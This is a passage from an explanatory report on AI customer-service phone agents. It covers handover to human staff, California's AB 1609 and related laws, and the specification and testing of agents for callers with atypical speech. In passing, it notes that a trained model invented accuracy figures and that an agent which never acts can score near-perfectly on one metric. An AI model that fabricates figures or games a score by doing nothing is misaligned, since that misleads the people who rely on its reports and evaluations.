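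When an error cost four times as much as an escalation, GPT-5-mini made the right choice 65 per cent of the time. Telling it the costs and giving it more time to reason raised this to 87 per cent. After training on worked examples of the cost calculation, another small model, Qwen3.5-9B, chose correctly almost every time, even on a kind of case it had not seen in training.

That result shows that a model can learn to apply the handover rule when researchers supply the probability. Without it, the trained model made up accuracy figures and its score fell to about 84 per cent. A phone agent hearing an unfamiliar voice also lacks this probability, since nobody can tell it how often it fails similar callers.

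All these experiments used text, and none involved callers the interface was not designed for. The models in the HiL-Bench table date from early 2026, so newer ones may do better. An operator should still measure how often its own agent asks for help, because models differ so much.

### What the person at the other end needs

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic paper on handing work back to people, examines process plants in which a machine does the routine work and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge observes that designers often automate because they think the operator is unreliable, and then leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate.

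Operators in automated plants lose manual skills and forget knowledge they seldom use. Yet they take over only when conditions are abnormal, so they need to be "more rather than less skilled, and less rather than more loaded" than usual. They also lack context. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but an operator called in by an alarm has no time to do this. Closer monitoring would not solve the problem, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a screen where little happens for more than about half an hour.

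Unlike operators in a chemical plant, call centre clerks usually still take other calls, which keeps them in practice. In the Alibaba experiment, supervising workers continued to handle ordinary chats, and their ratings on those chats rose slightly, by 0.09 points. Wang and colleagues think a separate team of supervisors might notice trouble sooner but could lose its skills and become exhausted by angry customers. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. A call centre could have its staff take some relay calls from the start, rather than only after they have gone wrong.

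The work that remains is also harder. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a telemarketing experiment with 40 sales agents, in which an AI system filtered out uninterested customers. Less skilled agents took longer over the harder cases left to them and reported stress, while more skilled agents said they were more motivated. A manager who expects the same number of calls an hour as before will push staff to rush the people who need the most time.

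*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent handing over a task pass on the original request word for word, what it has tried, why it is escalating, enough detail to resume the task, and its suggestions for what to do next. If the interface was not designed for the caller, the agent should also pass on how she prefers to communicate. If the agent misheard her, its record of the request will be wrong, so the clerk who takes over should have access to the recording.

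The clerk also needs authority. Being handed over was no use to the Social Security callers who reached a person unable to help them. Neely asks whether the customer can reach someone "with the authority to say yes", a better test than whether she can reach a person at all. Bainbridge saw the same contradiction in plants that trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on them to supply the intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later reply to her paper, argues that human factors, the study of how people work with machines, tends to treat variation in people's performance as a liability to remove or control, when it is an indispensable asset. Informal accommodation is an example of such variation, and a clerk who has to read from the agent's script cannot provide it.

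Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until the fault is beyond control. A phone agent that keeps politely repeating the same question hides its failure in much the same way.

### Commonwealth Bank and the 45 jobs

A handover also requires enough staff to take it. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank planned to replace 45 of them with an AI voice bot on its customer enquiries line. According to ITPro, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

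The union disagreed and took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reports that union members said calls were increasing and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the 45 cuts and apologised. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. The workers could stay, move within the bank or leave with a payout.

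The dispute was about call volume. Neither side said that the bot had failed disabled customers or anyone else its interface was not designed for, so the case is not evidence about them. But it shows how easily a company can misjudge how many staff it still needs. A year later, the bank's contact centre was taking about 50,000 calls a day (Tarre, 2026, *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI*). If volumes in 2025 were similar, a reduction of 2,000 calls a week was less than 1 per cent of the total, and an ordinary rise in demand could easily have cancelled it out.

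When a company cuts too many staff, callers who need to be handed over to a person are among the first to suffer. Most customers can go back to the bot when the queue is long, but a caller the bot cannot understand has to wait or give up.

The bank has since built a new system with Microsoft that handles more than two million conversations a month. When it detects that a customer may be vulnerable, it passes the conversation and its context to a specialist, and an AI assistant helps with summaries and suggested replies. This gives staff much of the information that Bainbridge's operators lacked. But Rachel Round, who leads the bank's self-service teams, described the trigger as language that indicates vulnerability. A customer who words her request in an ordinary way might never set it off, even if the software cannot interpret the request.

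The bank says that customers resolved 84.6 per cent of self-service messaging interactions within the messaging channel in May 2026. This figure is close to a containment rate and does not show how many of the remaining customers reached a specialist and how many gave up.

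## California's right to a human agent and other legal duties

Companies have a reason to transfer too few calls to human agents, since callers suffer most of the harm when a call fails. A law can correct this by requiring transfers. California's AB 1609, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires them for large companies, but only when a customer manages to ask for a person.

Rick Chavez Zbur, a Democrat in the state Assembly, introduced the bill in January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 28 September, promising "less time running in circles with customer service chatbots", according to *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026).

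### What the law requires

The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces, applies to private businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally, whether or not they use a chatbot. They may not present a chatbot as a human. During business hours, they must give customers a simple way to request a customer service agent, which the law defines as a natural person. They must do this on every platform they use for customer service. After a request, the business has to make a "good faith effort" to do one of two things:

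- connect the customer to an agent within 15 minutes, or
- give her a specific appointment within one business day, at which an agent will call or connect with her.

Once a customer has reached an agent, the business must also try to limit each hold to 15 minutes and the customer's total waiting time to an hour.

A business can offer the appointment instead of the first option, although the headline of PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) makes the first option sound mandatory. A business also meets the good-faith test if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance, so a company with a sensible staffing plan would probably not be liable if customers waited 40 minutes on an unusually busy day. The law also excuses failures caused by emergencies, outages and other events beyond the company's control.

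Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so a customer who never reaches a person cannot sue under it. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but the law does not specify whether each failed call is a separate violation. If it is, 40 failed calls could cost a company up to $395,000. If a court treated the faulty phone system as one violation, the maximum would be $5,000, or 0.001% of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered.

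The law exempts nearly all of hospitals' dealings with patients, including appointments and bills. It also exempts credit reporting agencies, as well as telecoms and water services that comply with existing state rules. Pharmacies can comply by returning a call within one business hour. The law does not cover government offices, so it would not have helped Indiana's welfare claimants and will not help people who call Social Security.

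### A right that begins with a request

A business must connect a customer to a person only once she asks for one through the feature the business provides. A business has provided that feature if customers can ask "through commonly understood commands, prompts, menu selections, or verbal requests".

The word "or" appears to let a company accept only spoken requests. A man with severely slurred speech could then say "agent" ten times without the software recognising his request. A woman who stutters might block on the same word. The software might also hang up on a deaf caller while her relay operator was still typing out the greeting. Letting callers press a key at any time would help many of these people, but the law does not require it.

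A prosecutor could argue that software breaks the law if it cannot understand a particular customer, because the feature has to enable "a customer" to request an agent. The good-faith defence would not help the company, because it covers only the waiting times, not the duty to provide the feature. The company would reply that the feature only has to work for customers in general, and the words "commonly understood" support that reading. No court has decided the point, since the law is not yet in force.

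Company records may not reveal that software has failed to recognise requests for a person. Suppose 1,000 callers ask for a person and the software recognises 960 of the requests. If the company connects all 960 within 15 minutes, its records will show perfect compliance because the other 40 callers are not recorded as having asked. If the software recognised only 900 requests, the company would need fewer staff to comply.

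The law will probably do more for customers whom the software can understand. The design in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* can refuse a clear request, and a company covered by AB 1609 would find it hard to defend such a design.

### What the earlier drafts offered

Legislators considered broader versions of this right. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) publishes all the drafts, and these are the main changes for someone phoning a company:

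| Version | When the right to a person began | Time limit | Means of communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March | When a chatbot answered the call | 5 minutes | Business had to offer a phone line |
| 14 April | When the caller asked | 15 minutes | Customer chose text, email or phone |
| 10 June | When the caller asked | 15 minutes, or an appointment that was normally within an hour | No right to choose |
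| Enacted | When the caller asks through the feature | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | No right to choose, and no duty to add new channels |

Under the March draft, a caller whom the software could not understand would have reached a person just by staying on the line. This would have been expensive because the draft, taken literally, required a person for every caller still talking to a chatbot after five minutes, including those who were happy with it.

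The April draft added the choice of text, email or phone, and the choice was still in the bill when the Assembly passed it 56 to 16 in May, as the California State Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026) shows. The choice applied only after a customer had asked for a person, so it would not have helped someone whose request the software missed. But a deaf customer who clicked a button on a website could have insisted on dealing with the agent in writing. Under the enacted law, the company can respond to her typed request with an appointment for a phone call, and the 15-minute limit does not apply if she makes the request by email or web form.

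The 10 June amendments removed the customer's choice of channel after business groups objected to it. In a May letter on behalf of a coalition, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2026) argued that the clause might force every covered business to open a call centre. It also complained that the flexibility was "only at the election of the customer". Legislators could have addressed the first complaint by letting customers choose among the channels a business already had. The enacted law partly does this, because a customer who prefers to write can ask for a person in web chat, if the company offers it.

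On 13 August legislators added the sentence about "commonly understood" commands and deleted a requirement that the request feature be "clear and conspicuous". A company may therefore be able to comply by accepting the word "agent" without telling callers that they can say it. Callers would have to find out for themselves, as benefits specialists did with Social Security's bot.

### The unions' case and the objections to it

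District 9 of the Communications Workers of America, a union, sponsored the bill. In a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), the union argues that automated systems trap people in repetitive loops and that people can lose access to health care or work if they cannot get through. It also warns that the technology will displace customer service workers, whose labour it considers essential. Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur's office (2026) presented the bill as a compromise that would let businesses keep automating while customers kept the right to speak to a human.

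The committee also cites an Ipsos survey in which 88 per cent of respondents preferred to talk to a human and only 35 per cent said chatbots solved their problems effectively. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) says that chatbots have become more prevalent "and everybody hates them". These are good reasons to let frustrated customers leave a chatbot, but they do not address customers who cannot tell the chatbot they want to leave.

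That gap may reflect who took part in the debate. The listed supporters are mostly unions, along with groups such as California State Retirees and TechEquity Action. None is a disability organisation. The Assembly committee's analysis notes that chatbots can work less well in some languages and cultures but does not mention disability.

Business groups objected mainly to the time limits. CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a letter sent in April about the stricter March draft, argues that a fixed limit would lead staff to rush. Its example is a caller who claims to be the executor of a dead customer and wants to transfer a pension. Checking that claim takes time, and rushing the check raises the risk of fraud. The letter adds that calls take longer when there is a language barrier or the caller is unsure how to explain the problem.

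Customers with unusual needs have reason to take this objection seriously, because their calls, especially relay calls, are often among the longest. A manager trying to answer the next caller within 15 minutes may want to cut them short. But the law limits waiting times, not the length of calls, and a company with a long queue can offer appointments, so the pressure should be much weaker than under the March draft.

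In June, CalChamber (2026) asked legislators to apply the duty only "if a customer service chatbot is unable to address the customer's concerns", but they did not make this change. It would have made it easier for companies to keep customers with the chatbot, and a caller the chatbot could not understand might have had to prove that it had failed. In the same letter, CalChamber asked whether companies could connect a customer to any live representative or only to one who could solve the problem. The enacted text does not require the agent to have any particular skill or authority, so a company could comply by transferring customers to someone who cannot help them, as often happened to Social Security callers.

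InternetWorks, a trade group for online companies, told the Senate committee that the bill would discourage useful AI tools because offering a chatbot to even a few users could require a company to provide human support for all of them. This objection has little force against the final law, which requires a large company to let customers request a person whether or not it uses a chatbot.

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, criticized the March draft in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) for setting a five-minute limit that ignored ordinary fluctuations in demand. The longer limit and the appointments have largely resolved that problem. Its other criticism, that companies would not have to log or report response times, still applies to the law. Prosecutors may therefore have to rely on complaints from customers, and people who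 have given up on reaching a company may be unlikely to write to a prosecutor. The bill Zbur introduced stated an intention to require tracking, but later drafts dropped it.

The foundation would prefer a standard based on whether customers get their problems resolved, by a person or by software. This would help users the interface wasn't designed for, because a call they gave up on would count as a failure whether or not they had asked for a person. But someone other than the company would have to measure the results, since the company could count abandoned calls as resolved.

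### Duties that exist before anyone asks

AB 1609 is *request-triggered*, meaning a business has no duty to a particular customer under it until she asks. An *anticipatory* duty requires an organisation to prepare for certain users before any of them contacts it.

The United States already has such a duty for relay calls. If a business open to the public uses an automated system to receive and direct phone calls, the system must provide effective real-time communication with people who use a relay service. This rule is in the Department of Justice's Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) regulations, revised in 2010, and a similar rule covers state and local governments. The department wrote the rules with voicemail and push-button menus in mind, but an AI agent that answers and directs calls also fits the description.

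Suppose a bank's automated phone agent hangs up on a deaf woman because her relay operator has been silent for ten seconds. The bank has probably broken the relay rule, because its system should have worked for her from the start, but probably not AB 1609's rule on waiting times, because she has not asked for a person. A hospital whose phone agent did the same would probably break the relay rule too, since the ADA covers hospitals even though AB 1609 exempts them. AB 1609 does not replace duties under other laws, so a company that connects every recognised request to a person within 15 minutes can still be breaking federal law.

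She could also sue the bank herself, without waiting for a prosecutor to act. The ADA lets individuals seek a court order requiring a business to change its practices, but not damages. In California, a violation of the ADA also violates the state's Unruh Civil Rights Act, under which she can claim at least $4,000.

The relay rule, however, does not mention people who stutter or have slurred speech and speak for themselves. The ADA also requires companies to communicate effectively with disabled people, including those with speech disabilities, but this general duty gives a company much less guidance about what its phone agent has to do. Neither duty covers a caller whose only difficulty is an accent. The ADA does not apply to federal agencies, so a caller whom Social Security's bot could not understand would have to rely on the Rehabilitation Act, an older law against disability discrimination.

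Great Britain has a broader anticipatory duty. Under the Equality Act 2010, anyone who provides a service to the public must make reasonable adjustments if the way the service works puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage. For services, the duty is owed to disabled people in general, so a company must consider in advance who will be unable to use a voice-only phone line, rather than wait for a customer who stutters to complain before considering a text service.

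*Roads v Central Trains* (2004), decided under an earlier law with a similar duty, shows what this can involve. A wheelchair user at Thetford station in Norfolk could not cross the footbridge to the other platform, and the road route was too difficult for him. The Court of Appeal held that the train company should have provided and paid for an accessible taxi to take him round, though it did not have to rebuild the station.

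The British duty is also harder to apply than a 15-minute limit. Whether an adjustment is reasonable depends on its cost, the organisation's resources and how much it would help. A company may not know whether its phone line is lawful until a court decides, and the customer usually has to bring the case. The duty covers only disability, so it doesn't help someone who has no email address or whose accent the software can't recognise. AB 1609 is better in this respect, because any customer can ask for a person without explaining why.

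A legislature could combine the two approaches by keeping AB 1609's time limits and starting the clock when the software has twice failed to understand a caller, as well as when she asks for a person. This would cost much less than the March draft, since callers whom the chatbot was serving well would not start the clock. It would still miss callers whose speech the software did not detect, unless repeated silence also counted as a failure.

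### Other rights to a human agent

European Union Directive 2023/2673 gives customers a right to human help, but only for financial services sold at a distance. A customer dealing with an online tool such as a chatbot can request and obtain human intervention before signing a contract, and in justified cases afterwards. Member states had to apply the rules from 19 June 2026. The human agent must use the same language as the information the customer received before the contract, which helps people who could not explain their problem in another language. However, a customer who cannot use the online tool may have trouble making the request there.

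The Senate Judiciary Committee's June 2026 analysis describes a 2025 bill by two US senators that would make call centres disclose whether an agent is an AI and transfer customers to an American call centre on request. Such federal efforts had not succeeded by then.

Spain's customer service law, Law 10/2025, has a wider scope than the EU rule. It applies to large companies and to suppliers of basic services such as energy, water and telecoms. It took effect in December 2025, and companies have until the end of December 2026 to comply. Customers who phone can ask to speak to a person, and the general target is to answer 95 per cent of calls within three minutes on average. The law also provides for alternatives to voice calls for deaf customers, such as text messaging. A Spanish company therefore has to set up a written channel before a deaf customer needs one, whereas AB 1609 lets a Californian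 company continue to offer only a phone line.

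## How to specify and test which users an agent can serve

The British and Spanish laws require a company to prepare for disabled customers before they complain, so it has to find out in advance which customers its agent will fail to serve. The workers the agent will replace often know who these customers are, and the company should ask them while they still have their jobs.

### Recording what workers do

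A medical clinic might plan to have an AI agent answer its phone. Its receptionists may know that one patient needs a long time to finish a sentence and that another always calls through a relay service, but the appointment system records only that both patients booked.

Some receptionists won't think of what they do as making an exception, and others won't want to admit to breaking a rule, so asking about particular calls is likely to work better than asking whether they make exceptions. *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There* (Moharana, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) used this approach, called the *critical incident technique*, to interview 25 people who worked on AI at a large technology company. Each person described one to three real projects, including the difficulties and the outcome, before being asked for general suggestions. At the clinic, an interviewer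 could ask about the last caller for whom the usual procedure didn't work, how the receptionist noticed, and what she did about it.

If one receptionist in five would mention a particular kind of caller, interviewing ten receptionists gives an 89 per cent chance of hearing about that kind of caller at least once. Sitting beside receptionists for a few days would also reveal things they do without thinking, like the Shucle driver's glance in the mirror.

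A list of the exceptions workers made is also a record of the rules they broke, and a manager could use it to discipline them. The clinic is also asking for this list from workers whose jobs it may cut. Before the first interview, it should agree in writing that nobody will use the answers to judge a worker's performance. Someone from outside the clinic's management should do the interviews and write down what the caller needed and what helped, without the receptionist's name or the date. In a clinic with three receptionists, workers would be easy to identify even without names, so the interviewer should combine accounts from several clinics. Workers should be able to check the notes and strike things out.

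The clinic should not copy every exception receptionists make, because some are unfair, such as letting a friend jump the queue. Receptionists know only about patients who got through to them, so the clinic should also ask local disability organisations about people who never managed to use the phone line.

### Turning one exception into a requirement

Suppose a receptionist says that one patient's speech has been slurred since his stroke, so she asks him yes-or-no questions and reads the date back to him. "The agent should be patient with stroke patients" would be a poor requirement, because no test could show that the agent had failed it. The requirement should also refer to slurred speech instead of stroke, since many people who have had a stroke speak clearly and slurred speech often has other causes.

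A requirement that a tester could check might read like this:

- **Condition:** The agent has failed twice in a row to understand an answer.
- **Behaviour:** It switches to questions that the caller can answer with yes, no or a key press, and reads the appointment back before booking it.
- **Test:** Twenty people with moderately slurred speech each try to book an appointment.
- **Pass mark:** At least 18 get the right appointment from the agent, and the others reach a receptionist on the same call.

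Much of this is already in *Natural Language Interface Accessibility User Requirements* (2022), a draft from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. Under the draft, a system that cannot process what a user has said should prompt for clarification or present a menu of relevant choices. Systems should also repeat themselves on request, confirm details before doing anything irreversible, and let users correct mistakes by whatever input method they choose.

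W3C states that the document is not a set of baseline requirements, and the document contains no pass marks. A clinic can use it to check whether the receptionists' accounts have left anything out, but has to set the pass marks itself.

### The operational design domain

Engineers of automated vehicles state in advance the conditions a vehicle is designed for, such as certain roads, weather and times of day. These conditions are the vehicle's *operational design domain*. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) takes this definition from the international standard ISO 34501 and points out that the domain narrows what engineers have to test.

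When those conditions no longer hold, the vehicle must activate a fallback or move to a *minimal risk condition*, for example by stopping in a safe place (*Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains*, 2025).

A fallback has its own limits, as Waymo found when the San Francisco power cut overloaded its remote staff. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) proposes that manufacturers state which conditions the automated system can handle and, separately, which conditions the people controlling the vehicle remotely can handle. If neither can handle snow, the vehicle should not drive in it. A clinic's receptionists are also limited by their hours, the languages they speak and how well they can understand a caller they have never met.

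Several writers have proposed using such domains for AI more generally. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that nobody can assess a general-purpose model's risks for every conceivable use, so assessors should instead define where and how a particular system will operate. Her categories include the application, the people involved, the interface, and protected characteristics such as age, language and disability. Assessors then consider what could go wrong in each combination.

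These categories are useful for finding people a designer has forgotten, but "disability" is too broad to test. A wheelchair user and a person who stutters both have disabilities, but only the person who stutters is likely to have trouble with a phone agent. A specification should therefore describe how callers communicate, which also covers callers who have a strong accent but no disability.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies the idea to agents that run on large language models. It treats any guarantee about an agent as void once the agent leaves its domain. Permission can also be conditional. In one example, a robot may use a dimly lit corridor as long as it stays below a speed limit. Similarly, a phone agent might continue with a caller it has trouble understanding, provided it confirms every detail.

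A car can usually detect snow, but a phone agent that mishears a caller may assign high confidence to what it heard. W3C warns against using a system's confidence to decide when to ask someone to repeat themselves, unless tests in real use have shown that its confidence matches its accuracy for people with speech disabilities.

The other difference is moral, because a taxi company may keep its cars in the garage when it snows, but a clinic may not exclude a patient because she stutters. The clinic may leave her outside the agent's domain only if she has another way to get an appointment. Otherwise a company could define the domain as "callers with clear speech", report 99 per cent success within it, and leave everyone else out of the report. The specification should state which callers the agent serves on its own and the *coverage* of the whole service, including the fallback.

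### A sample specification for a clinic

*Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) suggests what to write down for AI agents in transport, including permitted actions, software versions, human supervision, fallback resources and excluded cases. The same headings suit a clinic. The numbers here are illustrative:

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Permitted tasks | Book, move or cancel an appointment; pass on a request for a repeat prescription |
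| Excluded tasks | Medical advice. A caller with an urgent symptom goes straight to a nurse, or to the emergency number when the clinic is closed. |
| Callers the agent serves alone | English and Spanish speakers, including those who pause for up to three seconds within a sentence; relay callers |
| Conditional cases | After two misunderstandings in a row, the agent continues only with yes-or-no questions, key presses and a read-back of every detail. |
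| Signs that a call is outside the domain | A third misunderstanding; 15 seconds of sound without recognisable words; a request for a person; the 0 key at any time |
| Response outside the domain | A receptionist takes over within two minutes. When the clinic is closed, staff reply the next working morning in the way the patient prefers. |
| Limits of the fallback | Two receptionists from 8 am to 6 pm, in English and Spanish. Patients they cannot understand by phone can use text messages. |
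| Time to answer | The agent never ends a call because of silence. On relay calls it waits 60 seconds before asking whether the caller is still there. |
| Versions | Test results apply only to the model, speech detector and settings that the clinic tested. |

The rule about silence follows W3C, which says that systems should not limit how long users can take to respond unless there is a compelling reason. W3C also suggests periodic reminders that the system is waiting, but only as an option, because they distract some people or make them anxious.

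Waiting three seconds after every sentence would make the agent slow for everybody. The American Foundation for the Blind recommends that voice systems allow for stuttering and let users adjust the response time. The clinic could store a longer wait for patients who want one and use a shorter one for everyone else, but on a patient's first call the agent would still need to use the longer wait or offer an easy way to ask for it.

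Evidence also supports reading details back one at a time. *τ-Elicitation* found that success fell as the number of details rose, roughly as if an agent had a 77 per cent chance of getting each one right. At that rate, an agent would get two details right 59 per cent of the time. It would get all three details a clinic typically needs (a name, a date of birth and a phone number) right 46 per cent of the time. On tasks with several details, checking each answer and trying again before moving on raised accuracy from 64 to 82 per cent.

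### What an average hides

Suppose the clinic's agent succeeds with 97 per cent of most callers but only 40 per cent of a group that makes 2 per cent of the calls. Its overall success rate is:

0.98 × 97% + 0.02 × 40% = 95.9%

If the agent served everyone as well as it serves the other callers, its average success rate would be 97 per cent, so very poor service to the small group lowers the average by about one percentage point. An update could make the agent fail every caller in this group without lowering the average if success among the other callers rose from 97 to 97.8 per cent. The clinic should set a pass mark for each group and publish the worst result beside the average.

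The test should also measure more than completed bookings, because success rates alone would not have shown the extra spelling that *τ-Elicitation* recorded for callers who mispronounced words.

An agent can score well on some measures by doing nothing. Bhosale and colleagues scored agents on how well they ignored coughs, background speech and other distractions. They noted that an agent that never acts gets a nearly perfect score, so they interpreted this score together with how much of the necessary work the agent did.

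### How many test calls are enough?

If an agent fails a fraction *p* of calls, the chance that it gets through *n* independent calls without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still consistent with a perfect result, at 95 per cent confidence, set this chance equal to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n* when *n* is large

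| Tests, all successful | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

One failure in 300 calls raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent. A tester who sees one failure would need 473 calls in total to bring the limit back to 1 per cent.

The table also shows why a small study with a few disabled participants provides so little evidence. One manager told Moharana and colleagues that her team aimed for 10 per cent of participants to identify as disabled, which means two people in a study of 20. If both succeed, the true failure rate could still be 78 per cent. The two may also have quite different disabilities.

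Recruiting people from a small group is a much faster way to collect data than waiting for them to call. If the group makes 0.5 per cent of calls, a clinic needs about 60,000 random calls to get 300 from that group. At 200 calls a day, this would take 300 working days, and somebody would still have to work out which callers belonged to the group.

Repeated calls by the same people do not count as independent tests. If ten people who stutter each complete 30 calls, the clinic has 300 successful calls but has tested only ten voices. The agent could still be unable to serve as many as 26 per cent of people who stutter. The same problem arises in testing people with worn fingerprints, since those who fail once are likely to fail again.

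A single clinic cannot recruit 300 people with every kind of atypical speech. The company that sells the agent could do so once and share the results with all its customers. The clinic could then run a smaller test of its own phone line, settings and receptionists. It should count a patient as served if either the agent or a receptionist books her the right appointment, but report the two kinds of booking separately.

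Test results should also include a margin of error. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, the best agent completed 44.7 per cent of 264 simulated calls, with a 95 per cent interval from 38.8 to 50.7. The next two completed 40.1 and 39.2 per cent. The intervals overlap, so the ranking gives a clinic little reason to choose one of the three over the others.

### Testing combinations of difficulties

Callers rarely differ from the expected user in only one way. A man who stutters may also be on a noisy street, and a relay caller may have a new surname. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) says nobody can list every driving situation, so test cases should at least cover all the essential ones in the design.

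One systematic method is *pairwise testing*, which tries every pair of values together at least once but not every full combination. Here is a small version, in which three attributes each have two values:

| Test call | Speech | Line | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fluent | Quiet | Book |
| 2 | Fluent | Noisy | Cancel |
| 3 | Stuttered | Quiet | Cancel |
| 4 | Stuttered | Noisy | Book |

There are eight possible combinations, but these four calls include every pair. Stuttered speech, for example, occurs with both lines and both tasks.

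Testing every pair of values instead of every combination saves quickly growing numbers of tests as attributes are added. If the clinic chose five attributes, such as speech, accent, line, task and way of proving identity, with four values for each, there would be 4<sup>5</sup>, or 1,024, combinations. Any two attributes have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so at least 16 tests are necessary, and a known arrangement covers every pair in exactly 16. Some combinations make no sense, such as a caller's accent on a text relay call, and avoiding them may take a few extra tests.

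Pairwise testing finds failures caused by one attribute or by two together, but it can miss failures that occur only when three attributes combine. The 16 tests include only a quarter of all three-way combinations. The discussion of Alkhatib and Bernstein described a caller who is deaf, has no email address and has recently changed her name, and her combination could easily be among those left out. The clinic should add such cases by hand when receptionists mention them.

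Sixteen calls, one per combination, also can't show how often each combination works, because an agent may succeed on one call and fail on an identical one. Running each combination 300 times would take 4,800 calls, which is practical with synthetic callers but hardly with real ones.

Test results also depend on the choice of tasks. Bhosale and colleagues ran the same kinds of conversation in banking, insurance, travel, healthcare and logistics, along with a navigation task, and one agent's success rate ranged from 20 to 67 per cent depending on the subject. A vendor's good results at a bank are therefore weak evidence that its agent will work well in a clinic.

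### Simulated users

A language model can play the customer thousands of times at little cost. The best-known tests of this kind are the τ-bench family. In the original τ-bench, from 2024, a simulated customer asks a text agent to change an order or a flight, and a program checks whether the database ends up in the right state. Sierra, a customer-service software company, maintains the tests, and its current version, *τ³-Bench*, also covers voice calls and searches through company documents.

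These tests are good for comparing agents and tracking progress, which has been fast. The best voice agent in *τ-Voice* completed 30 per cent of tasks in August 2025 and 67 per cent in April 2026, according to an update by Ray and colleagues. The best text agents completed about 85 per cent.

But the simulated callers in *τ-Voice* are unlike many patients. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator is more patient than real users and has perfect memory. It also receives the agent's words as text, so it cannot reveal that an agent speaks too fast for a hard-of-hearing caller. Its seven personas differ in accent and demographic background, but Ray and colleagues leave testing across different speech patterns to future work.

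#### How closely do they resemble people?

The largest direct comparison of human and simulated users is by Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and had 31 language models play the same role with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with the models.

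The simulators made things easy for the agent by giving complete information at the start and rarely complaining. About 29 per cent of people's messages were short, compared with 1 per cent of those from GPT-4o, one of the simulators. GPT-4o was polite in 49 per cent of its messages, while people were polite in 15 per cent of theirs. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. Giving one simulator a persona based on these findings made some of its behaviour more human, but its overall score for resembling people fell.

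Zhou and colleagues also asked participants whether the agent had done what they wanted. Participants said that 71 per cent of the conversations the program had marked as failures were successful, and that a third of those it had marked as successes had failed or only partly succeeded. Some of this disagreement may have arisen because participants did not notice a wrong entry in the database, so neither judgement can simply replace the other.

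Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, looked at who the simulated users represent. They recruited about 40 people for most groups in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and each person carried out four of 18 retail tasks by typing to an agent:

| US participants | Agent succeeded | Average gap from simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
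| Speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| The same, aged 55 and over (22 people) | 33.4% | 20.5 points |

The researchers calculated each gap at six levels of difficulty and then averaged the results. They had chosen the tasks so that the agent's success rate with simulated users averaged 50 per cent. A tester who compared only the averages would have concluded that the simulation was almost perfect for speakers of Standard American English, and would have seen only about half of the gap for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The participants typed, so poor speech recognition cannot explain the difference.

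Changing the simulator can also change the result. The same agent's success rate was 67.0 per cent when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Simulated users can also violate their instructions, for example by giving away information too early or inventing facts. *UserProxyBench* (2026) found violations in nearly a quarter of successful runs.

Simulation can also underestimate an agent. Seshadri and colleagues found that on the hardest tasks, which the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with 31 per cent of US participants. Both studies used older models and typed retail or airline tasks, so the gap between simulated and real users could be quite different at a clinic.

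Zhou and colleagues recruited their human participants through an online platform and had them type, so all of them could already use the interface. The researchers note that these participants represent one mostly English-speaking US population. If simulators resemble even these people imperfectly, there is little reason to trust them to imitate someone with aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke. A tester could add an artificial stutter to a synthetic voice, but the test would measure how the agent handles the tester's idea of a stutter.

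*NeuroDivSim* (2026) summarises older research on designers who imitate a disability to understand it. People can mistake the imitation for the real experience, and it can lower their opinion of what disabled people can do. The paper's tool shows designers how their own assumptions about a user affect a task, rather than playing a neurodivergent person. This is a more modest and defensible use of simulation.

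### Testing with recruited users

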